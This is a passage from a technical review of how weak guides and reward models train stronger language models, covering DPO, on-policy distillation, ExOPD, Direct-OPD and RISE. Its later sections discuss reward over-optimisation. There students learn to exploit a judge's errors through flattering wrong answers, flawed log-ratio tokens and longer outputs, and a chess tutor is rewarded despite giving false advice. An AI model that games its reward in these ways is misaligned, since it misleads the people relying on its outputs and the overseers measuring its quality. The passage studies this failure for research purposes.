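|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 1.9 |
| After training | 2% | 9% | 36% | 53% | 2.4 |

Both answers in the pair are worse than the student's average, yet the average rises. The student writes the preferred answer less often than before. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how the probability of one answer changes relative to the other. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the worse answer's falls further, and the lost probability goes to other answers. Here it goes to the best answers, because whatever makes one check more likely than none also makes three more likely than two.

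Delta learning also relies on pretraining, because the student must already represent the difference between the paired answers as something that applies to other answers. If it treated every answer as unrelated to the rest, training on the pair would only shift probability between those two, and answers better than both would become no more likely. The student must also learn the right difference. If the better answer is also twice as long, the student may learn to write longer answers. And if checking more than three steps wastes time, the same training signal may push the student to check too many.

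An experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this, although an outside reward decided which answer was better. The guide was a Llama 2 model that attempted household tasks, science experiments and online shopping in simulators, which scored each attempt. Ye and colleagues paired attempts that began with the same actions but then diverged and ended with different scores, and they trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

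On the shopping task, a Llama 3 student with 8 billion parameters earned an average reward of 60.8 after imitating expert demonstrations, while its 7-billion-parameter guide earned 47.1. Training on the guide's pairs raised the student to 61.3, and training on pairs from a 13-billion-parameter guide raised it to 62.0. These gains are small, but the student was already well ahead of the 7-billion-parameter guide, so copying that guide's typical attempts would probably have made it worse.

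The student's score also depended on how Ye and colleagues paired the attempts. On the household tasks, the student scored 59.7 before this training, 60.4 with randomly paired attempts and 61.9 with pairs that shared their first actions. A shared beginning removes most of the irrelevant differences between two attempts and leaves the decision that changed the outcome. The student scored 65.7 when it imitated a path that a search had pieced together from the best parts of the guide's attempts, but it did not make that larger gain by learning from differences between attempts.

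This test is weaker than the hypothesis requires. Some of the guide's successful attempts may have been better than the student's own would have been on the same task, and the simulator identified which attempts had succeeded. The result supports the narrower claim that a weak guide's text can improve a stronger student when the reward comes from an outside source. A related idea uses how training changed a weak model, instead of the difference between two of the model's answers.

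### From better labels to a better writer

None of these experiments tests the whole process, in which a weak guide's judgements train a reward model and that model is then used to train a student by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues deliberately left out the last step and treated the reward model's accuracy as the goal. Jeon and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, trained students to write or act, but on fixed sets of text and without a separate reward model.

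Le and colleagues came somewhat closer by having their reward models pick the best of four existing answers to each prompt. The models with protected representations picked the right one 2.22 percentage points more often than the plain students. But choosing among four answers exposes far fewer of a reward model's errors than reinforcement learning does.

In a full run, weak-to-strong generalisation could help in two places. A large reward model might discard some of the guide's errors while learning from the guide's comparisons, which would make it a better judge than the guide. The student could then use that reward to draw on its own abilities. Whether reinforcement learning can do more than this is disputed, mostly on the basis of pass@k results. The combined gain is hard to predict because a reward model's accuracy can be a poor indicator of the quality of the student it trains, as it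 was in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

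## Rewarding the change in a guide instead of its answers

Besides using a guide's labels and verdicts, a developer can reward the student for writing as the guide would, but perfect training on that reward usually produces a copy of the guide. The student has a better chance of surpassing the guide if the developer still has the version of the guide from before its last round of training. The developer can then compare the two versions to see what that training changed, and reward the student for that change. The student can take the change further than the guide did, or apply it from a different starting point.

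### Rewards for resembling the guide

On-policy distillation is the standard method of this kind. The student writes a text $y$, and training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{guide}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The optimum, as in the first section, is the guide itself, errors included.

Distillation also passes on the guide's style. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities that a small student and its guide gave to the tokens of 8,192 mathematics solutions. The average difference was 1.23 for tokens related to wording and formatting, and 0.35 for mathematical ones. These differences set the size of each update, so the average update was 3.5 times as large for style tokens. But mathematical tokens were almost eight times as common, so they probably still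 received more of the training overall.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) rewarded resemblance to the guide more directly. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote answers, and the guide, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each one and gave a probability that it had written the answer itself. The reward was the logarithm of this probability. Training used no text written by the guide, and the answer key was used only in the final test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the trained student's score averaged over three runs.

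| Task | Student before | Student after | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57.9 | 70.3 | 83.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.7 | 68.8 | 96.3 |
| Programming | 38.8 | 44.3 | 67.1 |
| Database queries | 47.9 | 59.8 | 78.2 |

The student improved on every task but finished 13 to 28 points below its guide. It improved because the guide was more likely to claim correct answers as its own. When the student gave both right and wrong answers to a question, the right ones earned a higher average reward 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the task. Asking the guide whether each answer was correct worked about as well on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, one of the three runs with this method collapsed. So the reward for resemblance seems to act mostly as an indirect judgement of correctness.

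A student that wrote exactly like the guide would in theory be indistinguishable from it, but the student could earn a higher reward by writing only the kinds of answer that the guide rates most likely to be its own. In mathematics, the guide gave its own answers an average probability of 43% of being its own. By the end of one run, the student's answers averaged 46%, although the student solved 67% of the test problems and the guide 96%. The 43% and 46% averages come from different samples of questions, but they suggest that the student had little left to learn from this reward.

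In a single run with GPT-5 Mini as the guide, the student's score on the same task fell by 22.7 points. The guide already claimed 85% of the student's mathematics answers at the start, and the student then drifted into a format that the scoring program did not accept. Its scores on the other three tasks rose by 7 to 16 points.

### Going past the guide

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed how to turn distillation into a method that aims beyond the guide. They start from the KL divergence above and bring in a reference model by adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Minimising the divergence then becomes

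$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the objective of KL-penalised reinforcement learning from the first section, with $\beta=1$ and the guide's implicit reward in place of $r$. The reward is positive for texts that the guide is more likely than the reference to write. Any model can serve as the reference, because the reference cancels out when the reward and the penalty have equal weight.

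It stops cancelling when the weights differ. If the reward has a weight of $\lambda$, the formula for the best student gives

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the best student is the reference, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the guide. Values in between blend the two. Above 1, the student continues past the guide in the direction from the reference to the guide. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD.

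Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and that the reference is right 50% of the time and the guide 70%. The odds of being right are then 1 for the reference and 7:3, or about 2.33, for the guide. With $\lambda=1.25$ the student's odds are $2.33^{1.25}\approx 2.88$, so it is right about 74% of the time. If training had lowered the guide to 40%, the guide's odds would be about 0.67 and the student's would be $0.67^{1.25}\approx 0.60$. The student would then be right about 38% of the time, because extrapolation amplifies harmful changes between the reference and the guide as well as helpful ones.

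When the guide was itself trained from the reference by reinforcement learning, the student can be seen as surpassing it by continuing that training. If the guide were the exact optimum for some reward with a penalty of $\beta$, the extrapolated student would be the exact optimum for the same reward with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1.25$, the student's penalty is 20% smaller than the guide's. On this interpretation, the student should be compared with the guide after more training.

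Yang and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen3-4B as the student. They trained copies of it with GRPO to produce a mathematics guide and a programming guide. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer, or for a program that passed every test, and 0 otherwise. They then trained the original model on each guide's token probabilities, using the original as the reference. The student wrote all the text. The scores are averages over four sets of contest mathematics problems and three programming benchmarks.

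| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Guide | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Guide after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | – |
| Student, plain distillation ($\lambda=1$) | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, ExOPD ($\lambda=1.25$) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Plain distillation brought the student almost exactly to the guide's level, as the theory predicts. Extrapolation took it two points past the mathematics guide in 50 steps, more than the guide gained from another 100 steps of its own training. The student's lead in programming was less than a point. Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after trying several values on these same benchmarks, so the results may be slightly inflated.

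Yang and colleagues next tried $\lambda=1.5$, which made training unstable and lowered the scores. If the log-ratio matched the true reward exactly, a larger $\lambda$ could only help the ideal student. They suggest that a few tokens have very large log-ratios for reasons unrelated to correctness, and that the student learns to exploit this flaw in its reward. The student's answers also got longer as $\lambda$ rose.

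Extrapolation also worked when one student learned from both guides at once. The student averaged 47.7 in mathematics and 62.0 in programming, beating the specialist guide in each subject. Another method, which averages the guides' weights and extrapolates the result without any training, scored slightly higher in programming (62.6), but its 45.0 in mathematics was below the mathematics guide's score.

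### Guides that did not grow out of the student

When the guide was a larger model, however, the students stayed well below it. With a 30-billion-parameter guide that averaged 59.7 in mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 42.6 through plain distillation and 45.3 through ExOPD. A 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 23.1 and 25.4 with the same two methods. Extrapolation helped both students, but a target beyond the guide is of limited use to a student that can't get near it.

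The reward is also less accurate in this setting. The log-ratio between a large guide and a small reference reflects every difference between the two models, such as facts that only the larger one has learned, and not just the changes that reinforcement learning made to the guide. Yang and colleagues therefore tried using the guide's earlier version as the reference. This improved the results further when their 4-billion-parameter guides trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student, but it requires access to that earlier version, which developers do not always release.

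Fang and colleagues later ran ExOPD on five pairs of guide and student and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. Yang and colleagues had already tried two of these pairs, the 30-billion-parameter guide with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter students.

| Guide | Student | Student before | Plain distillation | ExOPD | Guide's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | 25.0 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 62.0 |
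| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 1.7B | 25.0 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 73.8 |
| MiMo 7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 25.0 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | 36.1 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 8B | 37.0 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.8 |

ExOPD beat plain distillation in four of the five pairs, so the benefit of extrapolation held up fairly well. The exception was MiMo, the only guide from another family of models, where ExOPD scored more than six points below plain distillation. ExOPD never brought a student up to its guide's average. None of these guides was a retrained copy of the student, so the new runs don't test the two-point lead that Yang and colleagues found.

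### Applying the change to another student

Both versions of ExOPD aim at a point beyond the guide, which makes little sense for a student that is already better than the guide. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, keep the student's own starting model as the anchor and take only the change from the guide. Write $\pi_{\text{before}}$ and $\pi_{\text{after}}$ for a weak guide before and after reinforcement learning, and $\pi_{S}$ for the student's starting model. Their method, Direct-OPD, solves

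$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{S}),$$

and the best student is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{S}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose reinforcement learning raised the weak guide from 30% to 50% correct. Its odds of being correct rose from 3:7 to 1:1, a factor of 2.33. A student that starts at 60% has odds of 1.5, and with $\alpha=1$ the same factor raises them to 3.5, or about 78% correct. If the student had instead learned to copy the guide perfectly, it would have dropped to 50%. The calculation uses only the change in the guide's odds, not its final accuracy.

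The example assumes that the guide's change favors right answers over wrong ones by the same factor for the student's answers as for the guide's own. Nothing guarantees this. If the student solves a problem by a method that the weak guide never uses, both versions of the guide give the solution a tiny probability, and the ratio of those probabilities may mean very little.

In their main experiment, Feng and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-1.5B, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. They applied the difference between the two to three student models and tested the students on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest.

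| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide, through its own reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Qwen3-1.7B is the best evidence that a student can surpass its guide, because it started three points below JustRL-1.5B on the 2024 exam and finished seven above. The other two students were ahead of the guide from the start, so comparing the method with imitation is more useful for them. When Feng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B by plain distillation from JustRL-1.5B, its 2024 score fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the guide's own level. Rewarding the guide's change instead raised it to 63.1. Each exam has only 30 problems, but all six scores rose with this method.

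The students don't seem to have improved by becoming more like the guide. For the two Qwen3 students, which come from a different model family than the guide, the overlap between their most likely tokens and the guide's stayed fairly low throughout training.

A second guide, from another research group's training run, had improved from 61.8 to 72.5 on the 2024 paper. Transferring that change raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0 and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3 to 61.2. The method therefore does not depend on one particular guide, but a student that copied this guide perfectly would have scored higher than either of these two. Transferring the change makes most sense when the student is about as good as the guide or better.

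Feng and colleagues also tested whether using a small guide was better than training the larger model directly. They trained R1-Distill-7B by reinforcement learning, and separately trained R1-Distill-1.5B for the same number of steps and transferred the change. The transferred change gave the larger model better results than direct training when the small model had trained for 600 steps or more. It also took less computing time. On 32 processors, 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 for the large one, and the transfer added four hours on eight processors. In a similar test with Qwen3 models, the transfer only matched direct training. The guide is thus mainly a faster way to get gains that an outside reward can also produce.

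### When the change misleads

A log-ratio measures proportional change, which can be misleading when probabilities are very small. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* gives an example in which new information raises a guide's probability for the right token from 95% to 98%, and for a wrong token from 1% to 1.2%. The guide has improved, but the log-ratio is 0.03 for the right token and 0.18 for the wrong one, so the wrong token earns the larger reward. A guide trained to the exact optimum of a reward that favors right answers would never produce this pattern, but real training stops short of the optimum.

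The paper's remedy divides each increase in a token's probability by the largest increase that was possible. The right token gained 3 of a possible 5 points and scores 0.6, while the wrong one gained 0.2 of a possible 99 and scores 0.002. In the paper's experiments, the change was the difference between the guide's probabilities with and without written feedback on the student's answer. A method based on the log-ratio taught the student 41.7% of a set of invented facts, compared with 61.0% for plain distillation from the guide with feedback and 98.3% for the paper's full method. On most of the other benchmarks, the log-ratio method and plain distillation scored about the same. Direct-OPD uses the log-ratio differently from the method tested here. The full method also trained on text that the guide wrote, so the corrected score accounts for only part of its advantage.

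Feng and colleagues found similar trouble. They normally trained on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. When they extended this to 6,000, Qwen3-1.7B moved further in the direction of the guide's change, but its average over the two AIME papers after 40 steps was 45.6 instead of 48.8. They suspect that late in a long answer the student has reached text that neither version of the guide would write, where the log-ratio is large but unreliable. Higher rewards also did not reliably go with better accuracy.

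The right value of $\alpha$ is also hard to know in advance, because the size of the log-ratio depends on how strong a penalty the guide's developers used, which can't be determined from the two models. Feng and colleagues found that the best fixed value differed from pair to pair, so they let $\alpha$ vary between 0.5 and 2.5 during training. They raised it by 1% when the average reward in a batch was positive and lowered it by 1% when the average was negative. Raising $\alpha$ restrains a student that is collecting a lot of reward, since it may have drifted toward outputs for which the reward is unreliable.

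### The outside reward behind the guide

Neither ExOPD nor Direct-OPD uses an answer key while the student trains, but their guides had already learned from checkable answers. The log-ratio reflects what the guides learned from that outside reward. In terms of the data-processing argument, the reward still reaches the student through the guide's parameters, so when a student surpasses its guide this way, its improvement does not come from the guide's own judgement.

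*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) tested what happens when that outside reward is missing. The student serves as its own guide. After each GRPO update, which uses an answer key, RISE compares the student with an earlier version of itself and extrapolates the difference by a factor of 1.2, which shrinks to 1 by the end of training. It then distils the extrapolated model into the student. One variant extrapolates the token probabilities, using ExOPD's formula, and the other extrapolates the weights.

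Over three runs, the weight version raised Qwen3-8B's mathematics average to 62.4, compared with 60.1 for GRPO alone. The probability version raised Qwen3-1.7B's to 49.6, compared with 45.1. Both methods used the same answer key and the same number of sampled answers, so RISE improved the models more with the same reward, although training took 30% to 60% longer. When the researchers removed the answer key and extrapolated the changes that self-distillation alone had produced, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems fell to 2.4% within 60 steps, and the student's answers grew until they hit the length limit. Without the answer key to check the direction of the changes, each round amplified the drift from the previous one.

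Their measurements may also explain why a modest $\lambda$ works better than a large one. They took checkpoints from an ordinary GRPO run of Qwen3-1.7B and extended the total change in its weights in a straight line. After 50 steps, doubling the change added 7.3 points on AIME 2024. After 100 steps, doubling it lowered the score by about 15 points, and after 200 steps even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7. It seems that the more a model has already gained from training, the less its weights can move further in the same direction before its score drops.

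Li and colleagues did not compare RISE with ExOPD, saying that ExOPD needs a stronger outside model. It does not always need one, since the guides in Yang and colleagues' main experiment were copies of the student after reinforcement learning. A direct comparison would show whether it helps to keep renewing the guide as the student improves.

Fang and colleagues used a guide, instead of an answer key, to check the direction of each update. Their method sets the size of the update from the difference between the current student and the pretrained model it was built from. It applies the update only where the guide's token probabilities favor a change in the same direction. With this check, the 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 52.6 across six benchmarks, about ten points more than with plain distillation from the same guide. Without it, the student's answers shrank to 5 to 13 tokens and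 it scored zero on all six.

The 8-billion-parameter student surpassed its 30-billion-parameter guide, rising from 37.0 to 76.1 while the guide scored 73.8. Plain distillation reached 65.7 and ExOPD 67.0. This is the most surprising result of the group, because the student started far below the guide and this stage of training used no answer key. The guide still scored higher on two of the six benchmarks. The student also ran in a mode that skips the long reasoning its developers had trained it to write in another mode. Some of the gain may therefore come from the guide helping the student use reasoning it had already learned.

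## The objection that the student learns its guide's errors

When the guide supplies the reward, the student learns to write whatever the guide scores highly, whether or not it is good. The guide's wrong verdicts count as much as its right ones. The sceptic also argues that training finds the guide's mistakes far more often than chance would, because it favours high-scoring answers without distinguishing good ones from ones the guide overrates. On this view, a student that seems to have surpassed its guide has mostly learned where the guide is wrong.

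How much force the objection has depends on what kind of mistakes the guide makes.

### Mistakes that average out

Suppose a guide gives a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, but flips each verdict at random with probability $\varepsilon$. If $r$ is the correct verdict, the expected reward is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r+\varepsilon\,(1-r)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,r.$$

If the guide's error rate $\varepsilon$ is below one half, right answers receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, so the best answer stays the best. For example, a guide that errs 30% of the time gives right answers an average reward of 0.7 and wrong answers 0.3.

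In the formula for the best student under a KL penalty, the constant $\varepsilon$ cancels, and the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ has the same effect as raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, a penalty of 0.2 acts like a penalty of 0.5 with perfect verdicts, and a developer can compensate by lowering $\beta$. The remaining disadvantage is that training needs more verdicts, by a factor of roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, or about 6 times as many at a 30% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

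*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested reward models trained on noisy labels. The experiment treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained smaller models on its choices between pairs of answers. One version added randomness to these choices, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels wrong. The small models still picked out better answers as the amount of data grew, and the improvement followed the same kind of curve, although the fit was slightly looser. This kind of noise was relatively mild, since a label was most likely to be wrong when the two answers were almost equally good.

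A guide may also make the same error about an answer every time it judges it. Even this need not be fatal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that adds an independent error $Z$ to the true quality $X$, where both follow normal distributions. Among answers with score $s$, the average quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big).$$

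If the quality of answers and the guide's errors vary equally, half of any rise in the score is real improvement. The student improves less than its score does, but its quality never falls as the score rises. To show that training makes a student worse, a sceptic would have to show that the guide's errors depend on what the answer is like, or that they are far larger for a few answers than for the rest.

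### Mistakes that training seeks out

Suppose 30% of a student's answers are right and 69% are ordinary wrong answers. The remaining 1% are wrong answers that the judge overrates, perhaps because they sound unusually confident. The judge scores right answers 1, ordinary wrong answers 0 and overrated answers 1.5. The table shows the best student under a KL penalty for several values of $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Right | Plain wrong | Flattering | Average score from the judge |
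|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 53% | 45% | 3% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 22% | 6% | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 3% | 19% | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 1.42 |

At the start, the judge is wrong about only one answer in a hundred. Moderate training works well, but with the weakest penalty the student ends up worse than it began. As $\beta$ falls, answers that score above the student's current average become more common, and those that score below it become less common. Right answers score 1, so their share grows until the average reaches 1, at $\beta\approx0.30$, when 79% of answers are right. As $\beta$ falls further, flattering answers increasingly replace them.

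If the guide answers 60% of questions correctly, the student surpasses it at $\beta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.25$ but falls far behind at $\beta=0.1$. The guide's scores keep rising as $\beta$ falls, so the student would appear to improve steadily if the guide were also used to evaluate it. Making the flattering answers a hundred times rarer raises the student's peak accuracy to about 99% and delays the peak until $\beta$ is about 0.16, but accuracy still declines after that.

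This pattern, in which true quality falls while the reward still rises, is called over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured the effect in language models. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from Ouyang and colleagues, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and then supplied the reward. The student, a GPT-3 model usually with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote all the text.

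They trained students by PPO without a KL penalty. They also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the student writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. In both cases the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting student, these curves fitted the large model's score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

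Each method has its own $a$ and $b$. The coefficient $a$ reflects how fast the student gains, and $b$ reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. It falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial rather than from theory, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. The formulas do have some predictive power, since the team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it with samples of up to 60,000.

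Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same at every size, while $b$ fell steadily as the reward model grew. If $a=1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20 and raises the gain at the peak by about a third. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the large model's choices little better than chance.

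Gao and colleagues compared students of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found more of the reward model's weaknesses. The larger student gained less because it started from a better position, but its true score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between reward and true score was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that a student that could do so might behave differently.

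A reward model that learns from a guide's verdicts can be wrong because it fails to predict what the guide would prefer, or because the guide prefers the wrong answer. In these experiments the large reward model plays the guide's role, but its verdicts are correct by definition, so the curves measure only the first kind of error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for human labellers, who may choose answers that only appear to do what they wanted. More labels from the guide can reduce the first kind of error but not the second.

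### Newer models and more data

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with newer models and asked how far a student can safely move for a given amount of data. Their reward models were Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and another Qwen3 model wrote the answers. They first proved a limit for an idealised case. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence that the student may use, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of answers that suit a given prompt. The average gain is then at most

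$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit holds because a student that stays within $K$ of its starting point cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, whatever it has learned. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and give no information about answers they don't include. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

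The safe distance therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times as many comparisons allow only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence. The achievable gain grows even more slowly. If every answer suits every prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score the reward model could reach. A curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant, explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and for the smallest reward model the results were not enough to tell the two apart. Curves based on $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse.

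The close fit is surprising, because the idealised case assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's. A comparison then gives no information about other answers, while a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a student. They picked or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the reward model never had to score the unfamiliar text that a changing student produces. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve and to over-optimise, so a safe distance measured with one method does not apply to the other.

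Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that, like DPO, fit the student directly to comparisons, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these students' results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. One known fault of such training is that students learn to write longer answers. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

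### When an accurate reward model teaches badly

A reward model can also fail without ranking a single pair wrongly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, ignores how far apart the scores are. They measure the distance by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

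which is the spread of scores over the answers that the student actually writes.

If a student writes two answers equally often and they score 1 and 0, the better one has an advantage of 0.5. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the advantage is only 0.01, so the student learns very slowly. Multiplying every score by 50 would restore the advantage to 0.5 here, but it wouldn't fix a reward model whose large score differences are between answers the student never writes. Such a model is like a judge used to grading professional writers, who might rank a class of schoolchildren perfectly but give them all nearly the same mark.

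Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also showed that, for a simplified student with a separate adjustable probability for every answer, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can be fast if it gives one good answer a much higher score than all the others. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the student.

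They tested the theory on a Pythia student with 2.8 billion parameters, again treating a strong reward model's scores as the true rewards. All the rewards were on the same scale.

| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the student's answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons of the student's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
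| Learned from comparisons in the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true ranking, with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version of the true reward improved the student much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model could raise true quality faster than training on the true reward. This lead disappeared with longer training, because true quality levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

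After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to make the point. High variance was also not enough on its own. Among the public reward models they tried, training with the one that had the highest variance for every student raised that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match.

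This may help explain why the student models in Lee and colleagues' study did as well with AI judgements as with human ones, although the reward models trained on AI judgements predicted people's preferences less accurately. It also means that a guide's accuracy on a standard test can't confirm or refute the sceptic's objection. A large spread in scores speeds up learning from a reward model's mistakes as much as from its correct judgements.

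### A reward that overlooks false statements

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent case in which a capable guide seems to have made a model less accurate. The model in training, the student in this report's terms, was a chess tutor with 8 billion parameters. It read a position and a pupil's mistaken move, then wrote advice. GPT-5.4 played the pupil and chose a new move after reading the advice. Stockfish, a chess engine, scored how much the new move improved on the old one, and that score determined the reward.

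Stockfish evaluates moves very well, but this reward doesn't check whether the advice is true. An explanation that puts a piece on the wrong square earns full reward if the simulated pupil then plays a good move. GPT-5.4 also imitated a learner poorly. Without advice, it chose the real player's move only 23% of the time. Yang and colleagues had trained a much smaller model on players' records, and specialised versions of it matched the real move 51% of the time. They trained another tutor with the general version as the pupil, and chess players then rated the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

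| Tutor | Advice without misleading factual errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the pupil (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the pupil | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with Yang and colleagues' general pupil model | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The evidence that accuracy fell, as the sceptic would predict, is weak. Each percentage comes from 74 ratings, so the drop from 75.7% to 71.6% is a difference of three ratings. The quality of guidance, meanwhile, rose slightly. It is safer to conclude that reinforcement learning with the GPT-5.4 pupil did not improve accuracy.

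The rise to 90.5% is larger, but it has more than one possible cause. That tutor's reward also included a score for teaching style and a penalty for misdescribing the board, an error the other reward did not account for. The experiment does not separate the penalty's effect from that of the better pupil.

### Feedback that goes out of date

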